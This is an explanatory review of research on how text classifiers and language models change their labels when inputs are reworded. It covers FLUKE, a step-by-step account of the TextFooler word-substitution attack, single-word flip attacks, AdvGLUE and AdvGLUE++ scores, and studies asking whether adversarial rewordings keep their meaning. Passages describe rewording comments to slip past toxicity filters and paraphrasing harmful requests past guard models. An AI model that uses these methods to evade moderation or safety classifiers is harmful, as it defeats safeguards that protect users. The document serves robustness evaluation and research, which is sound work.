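Among the changes that keep the meaning, natural rewriting did more damage than mistakes in spelling or punctuation, perhaps partly because the rewrites changed more words. Still, people actually use these wordings. In Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore, "He would not say no" might become "He dun wan say no". The researchers had people from Singapore check the examples. For 21% of the texts in the dialogue task, rewriting in Singlish changed whether BERT was right. A classifier that works well on standard English may thus treat people differently depending on the variety of English they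 write.

Negation has the highest scores in the sentiment and dialogue tasks, but these scores don't mainly measure sensitivity to phrasing. The annotators judged that negation reversed the correct label for 53% of the reviews, 41% of the dialogues and 49% of the pronoun texts. In many of these cases, the classifier erred by keeping its old answer. Across the seven tests that mostly keep the meaning, the average score is 4.1% for sentiment, 5.8% for dialogue and 11.3% for pronouns.

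A score for one model on one test is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 100 texts. If U is 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, or roughly 6 percentage points either way. A model that scores 5% on a single test may therefore be no steadier than one that scores 10%. Averaging over seven tests, or about 700 texts, reduces the margin to about 2 points.

### The passive voice in the pronoun task

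Putting sentences in the passive had by far the highest score, 26%, of the changes that keep the meaning. T5, a fine-tuned classifier, had a U of 41% (confidence interval 32% to 51%), and even GPT-5, the steadiest model on this test, had 9.5% (5% to 17%). The two intervals are so far apart that the difference between the models is much too large to be chance.

However, making a sentence passive also changes the order of the names. "Billy beat Tommy because he had trained harder" becomes "Tommy was beaten by Billy because he had trained harder". "He" still means Billy, but Billy now comes second. A classifier that always chose the person named first would get the original right and the passive version wrong, even if it had no particular difficulty with passive verbs.

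The classifier also has to answer with 0 or 1, the position of its chosen candidate in a list of two. Otmakhova and colleagues don't report whether the list kept its original order after the change. If it was reordered to match the new sentence, the correct answer would have switched between 0 and 1, and a classifier biased toward one number would have done better or worse for that reason alone.

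Results on the other tasks suggest that word order is a large part of the problem. Changing a sentence to the passive gave an average U of only 6.8% for sentiment and 6.6% for dialogue, where the label doesn't usually depend on who is named first. The 26% is therefore a reason for caution on tasks where the classifier has to choose between people or things mentioned in the text, not an estimate of how passive sentences affect classifiers in general.

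### Are newer, larger or reasoning models steadier?

FLUKE includes three fine-tuned classifiers (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), three general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1), which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The general and reasoning models were used as prompted classifiers. The table gives each group's average U, in percent, on all 17 tests and on the seven that mostly keep the meaning.

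| Task | Tests | Fine-tuned | General | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | All 17 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Sentiment | Meaning mostly kept | 5.2 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Dialogue | All 17 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| Dialogue | Meaning mostly kept | 7.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Pronouns | All 17 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Pronouns | Meaning mostly kept | 14.7 | 10.5 | 7.4 |

On rewordings that keep the meaning, the prompted models were steadier than the fine-tuned ones in all three tasks. The advantage of reasoning is less clear. In the dialogue task, the reasoning models did about as well as the general ones on the seven tests that mostly keep the meaning. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models were as unsteady as the fine-tuned classifiers in this task. That is true across all 17 tests, but much of the unsteadiness comes from tests that change what the text is about. For instance, when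 the researchers replaced names and objects with ones from less familiar parts of the world, GPT-5 had a U of 18.5%, the highest of the eight models.

Models within the same group also differ widely. In the sentiment task, Claude 3.5 was the least steady of all eight models on these seven tests, averaging 6.9%, while GPT-4o was the steadiest at 2.0%. GPT-5 was almost as steady as GPT-4o in that task, at 2.1%, and much steadier in the pronoun task, at 5.8% against 13.0%. In the name-finding task, which isn't in the table, the reasoning models were the least steady group, averaging 11.2% over all 17 tests, against 8.1% for the fine-tuned models and 6.9% for the general ones.

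Some of the changes in the reasoning models' answers may come from random sampling rather than wording, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a temperature of 1, while the general models ran at 0. The paper doesn't report how often the models change their answers when the same text is repeated, so the reasoning models may be less sensitive to phrasing than their scores suggest. Otmakhova and colleagues also told GPT-5 exactly how each text had been changed, for example that a sentence was now in the passive, but this made no consistent difference.

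FLUKE compares models of different sizes only on school mathematics problems, where the model has to work out a number. For Llama 3.1, the average U fell from 10.8% in the version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 4.2% in the version with 70 billion, but was 5.5% in the version with 405 billion. Even the largest version had a U of 18% when negation changed the problem.

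Other studies find small models less steady, though on different tasks. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), like FLUKE, counted both the answers that became wrong and those that became right, in this case after edits to logic problems. Gemma 1B, a very small Google model, was highly unstable. Letting small models do more computation before answering made them considerably steadier on two of the sets of problems.

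*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* has the largest comparison, covering 34 models and multiple-choice questions with four options. Across six wordings of each question, the average model gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the question set. This is a set flip rate, so it can't be compared directly with the flip rates above. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the differences may come from changes in meaning.

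Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores on every set of questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that they chose the same option every time. Asking models to write out their reasoning and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered consistency by about 7%.

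Newer models from the same company seem less likely to switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one when a question is paraphrased. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing SimpleQA questions made 41.5% of GPT-3.5's correct answers incorrect, compared with 31.9% for GPT-4o and 11.3% for GPT-4.1. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. GPT-4.1 mini was right less often than GPT-4o on the original questions (15.7% against 19.8%), but only 16.6% of its correct answers became incorrect. These rates are much higher than one would expect for a task like sentiment classification, because SimpleQA questions are obscure factual ones that the models answer in their own words.

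### Models released in 2026

GPT-5, the newest model in FLUKE, came out in 2025. Several 2026 studies test later models, but on related problems, and none reports how often a 2026 model changes its label when someone rewords an ordinary text. Their results conflict on whether reasoning makes a model steadier.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to questions for GPT-5.4. On clean text, the model was about equally accurate with and without its thinking mode, but typing errors did more harm with thinking on, lowering average accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on mathematics problems and least on yes-or-no questions about a passage, the task closest to classification. The researchers used only 100 items, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

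*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that grade how well a robot has carried out an instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1 gave steadier and more accurate grades, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less accurate and more sensitive to the wording.

A model's overall results can stay steady while its individual decisions change. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 decision problems, and 262 of the new versions passed checks for meaning and natural English. Across these, none of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it made the type of choice under study, but individual choices may still have changed. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports such changes in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using irrelevant added text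 instead of rewording. Individual predictions flipped even though GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point at any level of reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4's by about two points at most.

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) comes closest to an ordinary labelling job. It used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. When the researchers reworded the instruction but not the task descriptions, the model kept between 84% and 89% of its labels.

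## How much worse is it when someone searches for the wording that flips the label?

A deliberate search changes many times more labels than ordinary rewording does. In FLUKE's tests on film reviews, rewordings that mostly kept the meaning changed about 5% of fine-tuned classifiers' answers. TextFooler, a word-substitution search from 2019, changed BERT's label on 87% of the film reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. But FLUKE tried one rewording of each kind per review, while TextFooler queried the classifier 166 times per review on average and stopped when it found a version that changed the label. TextFooler's result shows that such a version usually exists, but it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would happen to write one.

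### How the search works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* They assume an attacker who can't see inside the classifier but can submit any text and get back a label and a score. Perspective API gives its users such scores. A commenter who learns only that a comment was held back would need a search method that doesn't use scores.

The program works through a text as follows:

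1. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score of the current label falls. If the deletion changes the label, it also adds the rise in the new label's score. It then ranks the words by this total, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "when".
2. For the highest-ranked word, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms and keeps those that are the same part of speech.
3. It tries each one in the text and rejects it if another program, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new text as too different.
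4. If any of the remaining synonyms changes the label, it chooses the one that keeps the text closest to the original, and stops.
5. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word.

Small changes in the score can add up to a different label. With a threshold of 0.5, three replacements might lower a score from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.62 and then to 0.45, although none of them would have changed the label on its own.

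One film review complained that the characters were "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the label given by an LSTM, one of the older classifier designs.

The table gives the original results for BERT, on 1,000 texts from each collection.

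| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
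| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |

TextFooler's attack success rate ranges from 80% on fake news to 96% on entailment. These results are old, but researchers still compare new search methods with TextFooler.

### What the after-attack accuracy means

A single wrongly labelled version is enough for a review to count as an error, so an after-attack accuracy of 11.5% doesn't mean that BERT gets 88.5% of reworded reviews wrong. The true worst-case accuracy could be even lower than 11.5%, because TextFooler follows a single path through the possible replacements and may miss a label-flipping version that a more thorough search would find.

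Much of the drop in accuracy comes from choosing which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues picked the words at random but changed the same share of each text, BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews fell only to 68.3%, an attack success rate of 21% instead of 87%. On news topics it fell to 80.8%, and on entailment to 59.2%. The program still chose the replacements that lowered the score most, so even this version did not test ordinary rewording.

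The result also depends on how similar the new text has to be to the original. Without the limit on sentence similarity, BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews fell to 6.2%. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered entailment pairs, along with the originals. These people gave both versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. Later re-examinations of TextFooler's output have been less favourable.

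A rewording that flips one classifier's label often leaves another's unchanged. Jin and colleagues gave BERT reworded full-length film reviews that had fooled the LSTM, and it labelled 87.9% of them correctly. The attack transferred better with entailment pairs, where BERT correctly labelled only 59% to 68% of those that had fooled two other models. An attacker who can't query the target classifier would therefore have much less success, at least with long reviews.

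### One word is often enough

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) examined the output of TextFooler and two similar programs. Many of the versions that flipped the label differed from the original by only one word, including 49% of TextFooler's successful film reviews and 17% of its successful news stories. The same words also kept turning up. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly got business stories classified as technology news.

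To measure this weakness, they define the flip capability of a word. Take all the texts that the classifier labels correctly, and in each one put the word w in place of the first word, then of the second, and so on. Then

flip capability of w = (texts whose label flips for at least one position) / (texts labelled correctly)

The second measure, ρ (rho), describes the classifier instead of a single word. It is the share of all possible text-word pairs in which the word can't flip the text's label from any position. If V is the classifier's vocabulary and |V| the number of words in it,

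ρ = 1 − (1 / |V|) × Σ (flip capability of w)

where the sum runs over every word w in V. In other words, ρ is one minus the average flip capability. An attack success rate treats a text that only one word can flip the same as a text that thousands of words can flip, but ρ distinguishes between them.

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 words, and measuring ρ exactly means trying each of them in every position of every text. This took 197 hours on a graphics processor for a collection of news stories and 115 hours for film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for the news stories and 83.8% for the reviews, so on average about 2,700 different words could flip the label of a news story and about 4,900 could flip the label of a review.

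Nearly every word could flip some texts. Xu and colleagues found that 95% of the vocabulary had a flip capability of at least 6.5% on the news stories and 12.4% on the reviews. Among the strongest 0.1%, or about 30 words, flip capability reached 38.7% and 49.4%. These 30 words account for only a tiny share of all possible flips, because almost all other words contribute too, but an attacker needs only a short list of words that work on many texts.

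Both measures count every change of label as a failure, even when the new wording changes the meaning. If "great" is replaced with "awful" and a sentiment classifier correctly changes its label, that still counts against it. A classifier with a ρ of 100% would never change its label after a one-word change, even when it should. This is a reason for caution when retraining raises ρ, as it did in the same study.

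Xu and colleagues therefore also built a search designed to preserve the meaning. It tries only the 50 words with the highest flip capability, in different positions, and selects the most similar and fluent of the versions that change the label. They counted an attack as successful only if the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the original and altered texts a similarity above 0.8. Under this rule, changing one word flipped BERT's label on 82.7% of the news stories and 93.5% of the film reviews. TextFooler, which could change any number of words, flipped it on 65.2% and 72.4%.

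Human annotators who checked a sample found that the correct label stayed the same in 87% of the single-word versions of news stories and 93% of those of reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. If the sample is representative, one word was enough to cause a real mistake on about 72% of the news stories and 87% of the reviews. Many of the changes probably did alter the meaning, since the annotators rated the single-word versions' similarity to the originals at 3.5 out of 5 for news and 4.0 for reviews.

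The program finds the 50 words efficiently by using calculations from inside the classifier, which an outsider normally can't see. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could leak the list. If the model is public, anyone with the technical skill could make such a list, and people without that skill could then use it.

### AdvGLUE

Running a new search against every model takes a lot of computing, and results from different searches are hard to compare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, offer a fixed set of difficult texts instead, known as AdvGLUE. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests:

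- **SST-2:** is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- **QQP:** do two questions from Quora mean the same thing?
- **QNLI:** does a sentence contain the answer to a question?
- **MNLI and RTE:** does one text follow from another?

The texts come from 14 methods. Five, including TextFooler and a program that introduces typos, alter words. Another five alter whole sentences, either by changing their structure or by adding something irrelevant, such as a random web link or the words "and true is true". The last four supply examples that people wrote by hand or produced from templates.

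For the methods that alter words, Wang and colleagues attacked three classifiers: BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models. They then filtered the successful versions in three steps:

1. A version made to fool one of the classifiers had to fool the other two as well.
2. It could change no more than 15% of the words.
3. Five paid annotators labelled it. At least four had to agree, and their label had to be the same as the original's.

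The table shows what happened to every 100 successful versions, averaged over the five methods. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Task | Didn't fool all three classifiers | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose a different label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| QQP | 51 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| QNLI | 64 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
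| MNLI | 41 | 39 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| RTE | 56 | 21 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

Only 5% to 10% of the examples that Wang and colleagues generated passed both the automatic filters and the annotators' review. The filters removed most of the others before anyone read them. Of the examples that reached the annotators, 29% to 47% passed, depending on the task. These figures don't match what Wang and colleagues write in their abstract, that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

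Even these pass rates may be too low to represent word-substitution searches in general. If a replacement turns a positive review into a negative one, all three classifiers are likely to change their label, and the first filter will then keep the altered review. The annotators may therefore have seen an unusually high share of texts whose correct label had changed.

### Why ELECTRA's score is not a failure rate

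ELECTRA-large, one of the best fine-tuned models of the time, averaged 93.16% on GLUE but only 41.69% on AdvGLUE. BERT-large fell from 85.76% to 33.68%, and even DeBERTa-large, which scored highest on AdvGLUE, fell from 92.67% to 60.86%.

AdvGLUE includes its word-level texts because they fooled three other classifiers, so ELECTRA's 58% failure rate doesn't show how often a search could fool it, or how often it fails on reworded texts in general. On SST-2, TextFooler found a version that flipped the label for 95.4% of the sentences those three classifiers had labelled correctly, but only 9.0% had a version that passed all the filters. AdvGLUE contains no TextFooler version of the other 91%, so ELECTRA's score doesn't measure how it would handle them.

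This selection can push a score below what guessing would achieve. ELECTRA was right on 23% of the RTE examples, where guessing between the two labels would give about 50%. A score that low is only possible because so many of the texts lead the classifier to the wrong label. ELECTRA was not one of the three classifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked, so the result shows that it shares many of those classifiers' weaknesses.

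The score also covers much more than paraphrasing. Of the 4,978 texts in the test set, 933 contain deliberate typing errors, 1,013 contain an irrelevant addition, and 747 are new examples that people wrote or made from templates. Together these make up 54% of the set. The new examples have no original whose label could flip. One of them, "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", tests whether the classifier detects that the reviewer's opinion has changed. Wang and colleagues didn't apply the three filters to the additions or the new examples, because they considered these texts valid already.

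That leaves at most 46% for changes of wording or sentence structure, and some of those also include typing errors. ELECTRA scored 43% on the texts from TextFooler, 33% on those with irrelevant additions and 26% on a set of problems involving numbers. Near-synonyms were therefore a serious problem for ELECTRA, but not the main reason for its low average.

### How newer language models score

General language models used as prompted classifiers have done much better on AdvGLUE. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-4 scored 78.4%, about 10 points below its 88.3% on the original versions of the same texts. The best fine-tuned model on AdvGLUE's public ranking at the time scored 65.8%, about 27 points below its score on ordinary texts. A one-word change could still make GPT-4 misjudge the sentiment of a text, as when "experienced" was changed to "skilled" in one example. Warning it in the prompt that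 someone might have tampered with the text made almost no difference to its score.

However, the texts in AdvGLUE were made to fool BERT and RoBERTa, not GPT-4. *DecodingTrust* therefore introduced AdvGLUE++, a set of texts made by running five word-level searches against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three small language models closer in design to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored between 55.6% and 63.3% on these texts, depending on which model the searches had targeted.

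Some of this extra difficulty may come from faulty texts. The description of how AdvGLUE++ was made doesn't include a check by human annotators like the one for AdvGLUE. On the Quora questions altered to fool Alpaca, GPT-4 was right only 23% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 may share Alpaca's weaknesses, but replacing a word in one question can also easily change whether the two questions mean the same thing. GPT-4 would then be marked wrong for a correct answer.

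*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores. The table shows average percentages over the five tasks and separate results for sentiment.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | Sentiment, AdvGLUE | Sentiment, AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 85.4 | 68.9 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 82.1 |
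| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.0 | 58.5 | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.8 | 57.6 | 63.5 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 67.6 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 77.9 |

Deniz and colleagues label two of these models "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5" in their main tables, but the appendix shows that these were the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team tested the proprietary models in late 2025, so the largest models of 2026 may well do better.

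All seven models scored far above ELECTRA's 41.69%, but the comparison is only approximate. Deniz and colleagues used 576 texts from the part of AdvGLUE that has been public since 2021, while ELECTRA's score comes from the hidden part. The newer models may have seen the public texts and their labels in training. With so few texts, differences of two or three points between models mean little.

Recent language models clearly make far fewer errors on the wordings that fine-tuned classifiers got wrong in 2021. This doesn't show how well they would withstand a search aimed directly at them. Their averages were 15 to 21 points lower on AdvGLUE++, which comes from attacks on other language models, than on AdvGLUE, although all seven did better on the AdvGLUE++ sentiment texts.

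Deniz and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of each model's error the altered wording caused. This matters most for their most dramatic result, in which Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.9% over both sets but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's answers averaged 2.6%. They attribute the drop to extreme sensitivity to small changes in the input, but the tasks have only two or three labels, so random guessing would score between 33% and 50%. A score of 2.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable label, which it might also have done on the original texts.

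A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) found that compressing language models to save memory generally made them more robust on AdvGLUE++. They measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from the original texts to the altered ones, and a compressed model that makes more mistakes on the originals has less accuracy to lose.

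## Do the test rewordings really keep the meaning?

TextFooler's success rate of 87% on short film reviews shows a weakness in BERT only if the altered reviews still deserve their original labels. Critics of word-substitution searches argue that many don't, because the programs often substitute words with different meanings. In those cases the classifier may be right to change its label, and the success rate reflects flaws in the test texts more than flaws in the classifier.

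Morris and colleagues give examples of TextFooler's rewordings. A review that praised a film's makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became one about "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction". BERT's label changed from positive to negative both times, but many readers would also call the first reworded review negative.

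### What readers think of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and a genetic search, which makes many altered versions of a text and keeps changing the most promising ones. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic search's had more errors than the originals.

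Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the original and reworded texts were. Morris and colleagues consider this question too lenient, since people may call two texts similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

They then ran TextFooler again with stricter limits. They raised the minimum score for similarity in meaning between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any substitution in which the grammar checker found a new error. The table shows the results for BERT.

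| Texts | Meaning rating before (1–5) | Meaning rating after | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Film reviews, full length | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Textual entailment (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

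The limit on word similarity made the biggest difference. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two, the success rate went back up to between 53% and 87%.

### The estimate that 96% to 99% of successes are invalid

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make the broadest version of the objection in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four searches against BERT on news stories and Yelp reviews. TextFooler picks words with a high similarity score, and PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. BERT-Attack and BAE use a BERT model to predict which words would fit in place of the original. This is a poor guide to meaning, because "good" and "bad" often fit in the same place.

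For each search, crowd workers saw 100 substitutions with a few of the surrounding words. They rated how much they agreed that each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

| Search | Success on news (%) | Success on Yelp (%) | Average rating (1–7) | Substitutions rated above 5 (%) | Estimated share of successes that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
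| TextFooler | 85.0 | 90.5 | 3.47 | 24 | about 4% |
| PWWS | 65.0 | 92.2 | 2.70 | 13 | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 | 93.5 | 2.55 | 7 | under 2% |
| BAE | 14.3 | 31.5 | 1.85 | 3 | about 1% |

The last column is a calculation, because the workers rated single substitutions and most successful attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable substitutions and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words, then

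share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time. The rate falls to 0.24², or 5.8%, for two words and 0.24³, or 1.4%, for three. Nearly all of the estimated 4% comes from attacks that change one or two words.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent, but some texts probably offer more harmless replacements than others. Suppose that 60% of substitutions are acceptable in three texts out of ten, and 8.6% in the other seven. The overall share is still 24%, but the share of valid three-word attacks is

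0.3 × 0.6³ + 0.7 × 0.086³ = 6.5%

This is almost five times the 1.4% from the formula. In the extreme case, where each text's substitutions are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutions aren't independent, but argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous. Several changes that are each acceptable may together alter a sentence's meaning, and most of the searches make the last substitution as mild as they can, which raises the average rating. Both points are reasonable, but neither accounts for differences between texts. Ratings of whole texts would avoid this problem, and those that Morris and colleagues collected for TextFooler were close to the middle of the scale. These ratings are hard to interpret as a share of valid texts, but they seem more favourable than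 4%.

The estimate also depends on the threshold. An average of "somewhat agree" isn't a strict requirement for a paraphrase, and only 12% of TextFooler's substitutions would pass if the threshold were "agree". But the ratings measure whether the meaning is preserved, and a sentiment classifier only has to get the sentiment right. If a program changes "the waiter was rude" to "the cook was rude", workers should reject the substitution, yet the review is still negative. The estimate is therefore good evidence that most of these texts aren't paraphrases, but it doesn't show that BERT's new labels were correct.

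The ratings also depended on the instructions. In a first trial, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning.

### Why the automatic checks miss bad substitutions

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked at 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" matches the sense in "I highly recommend it". They judged the replacements using WordNet instead of human readers, so they may have rejected some that people would accept.

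The searches are supposed to filter out bad replacements by using a program such as the Universal Sentence Encoder to score how similar the reworded sentence is to the original. Chiang and Lee found that this program gives a sentence about the same score whether its words are replaced with synonyms or antonyms. Even after they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the similarity generally stayed above 0.8. Many searches set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Xu and colleagues required a similarity above 0.8 for their single-word attacks. That rule therefore offers little assurance by itself, but they also collected human labels.

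Hauser and colleagues point out another problem with TextFooler. It compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text can drift away from the original in small steps. When they made it compare each version with the original instead, keeping the same minimum similarity, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news stories and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

Stricter limits don't fully solve the problem. Chiang and Lee noticed that the stricter version of TextFooler often just changes the ending of a verb, which tends to make the sentence ungrammatical. To test the grammar checker, they put verbs into the wrong form in 1,039 news texts, an average of 4.37 per text, and the checker found only 0.97 errors per text. Hauser and colleagues found that such strict limits also exclude substitutions that people consider acceptable. The success rates of 5% to 15% under the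 stricter limits therefore include some ungrammatical texts and leave out some acceptable ones.

### The label often survives when the meaning doesn't

To find out whether a flip is a mistake, researchers can ask people to label the altered text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 participants and nine word-substitution searches. The participants read short reviews and chose "positive" or "negative". They gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so they disagreed with about one label in nine even when nobody had changed the text.

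Participants labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, not significantly lower than for the originals, but only 55.4% of BAE's, little better than guessing. They were much less satisfied with how well the texts kept the original meaning, which they rated on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.11 across the searches and 2.47 for TextFooler. TextFooler therefore usually keeps the sentiment of a review but changes other things it says.

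*TCAB* reports lower figures for sentiment. Five workers rated each of 5,581 texts altered by twelve attack methods, some of which misspell words. Only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts, depending on the collection, kept their original label, compared with about 81% of the abusive comments.

Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how they counted. Dyrmishi and colleagues made participants choose between two labels, so someone who couldn't tell would still be right half the time. If everyone who couldn't tell had guessed, an accuracy of 71.9% would mean that readers recognised the sentiment in only about 44% of the altered texts, compared with 78% of the originals. In *TCAB*, a positive or negative text that workers found neutral counted as having lost its label. The workers didn't rate the unaltered texts, so the attacks may not have caused every lost label.

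The result for abusive comments matters more for moderation. The reworded comments had all got past a classifier that correctly marked the originals as toxic, but readers still found about four in five of the reworded versions toxic.

### Can people find better wordings?

People might choose better replacement words than programs do. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues had 43 crowd workers try to change RoBERTa's label on 170 film reviews. The workers could only replace single words, and they saw the classifier's response after every change. They were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact.

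The workers flipped RoBERTa's label on 48.8% of the reviews. A separate group of people then rated the sentiment of the new versions, and only 58% of those that flipped the label had kept the original sentiment. By this measure, the workers fooled RoBERTa without changing the sentiment for roughly 28% of the reviews. The four programs that Mozes and colleagues tested on the same reviews kept the sentiment in 82% to 93% of their successful rewordings, and TextFooler had the highest rate.

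People can change a classifier's decision by rewording a text by hand while keeping its meaning, but they were worse at this than the best programs. However, they needed only about 11 queries for each successful rewording that kept the sentiment, while TextFooler needed 515. An ordinary commenter who gets some feedback from a filter could manage 11 attempts.

One review in the study called a film "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind", and RoBERTa switched to "positive". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", with the same effect. "Neatest" is nearly the opposite of "dullest", but readers still gave TextFooler's version the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of the review made the writer's opinion clear. A long text can keep its correct label even if a program replaces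 one of its words with a very poor synonym.

### Paraphrasing and translation tools

Programs that rewrite whole sentences can also change a text in ways that matter to a classifier. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, compared classifiers' predictions before and after such rewriting. After a paraphrasing tool rewrote a set of English tweets, a classifier marked far fewer of them as hateful. In one tweet, the tool dropped the word "Savage" from a remark about Indians "living up to their reputation", which made the remark milder, though still prejudiced.

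A classifier that guesses the writer's gender attributed 56% of a set of Italian reviews to men, and 64% after translation into English. The true share was 52%. Sentiment, by contrast, changed little when Spanish tweets were translated into English.

Bianchi and colleagues measured all this with classifiers, which may themselves react to harmless changes of wording. The drop in hateful tweets could mean that the tool softened them, that the classifier failed to recognise the new wordings, or both. The "Savage" example shows that some softening happened, but not how much.

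The same doubt affects tests of guard models. Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrases of texts that six guard models had confidently rated safe or unsafe. Paraphrasing flipped the ratings of fewer than 1% of the safe texts but 36% to 75% of the unsafe ones. Guard models that fail to recognise reworded harmful requests would produce this pattern, but so would a paraphrasing tool that makes harmful texts milder. The flip rates alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the paraphrases.

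### Letting a language model certify the meaning

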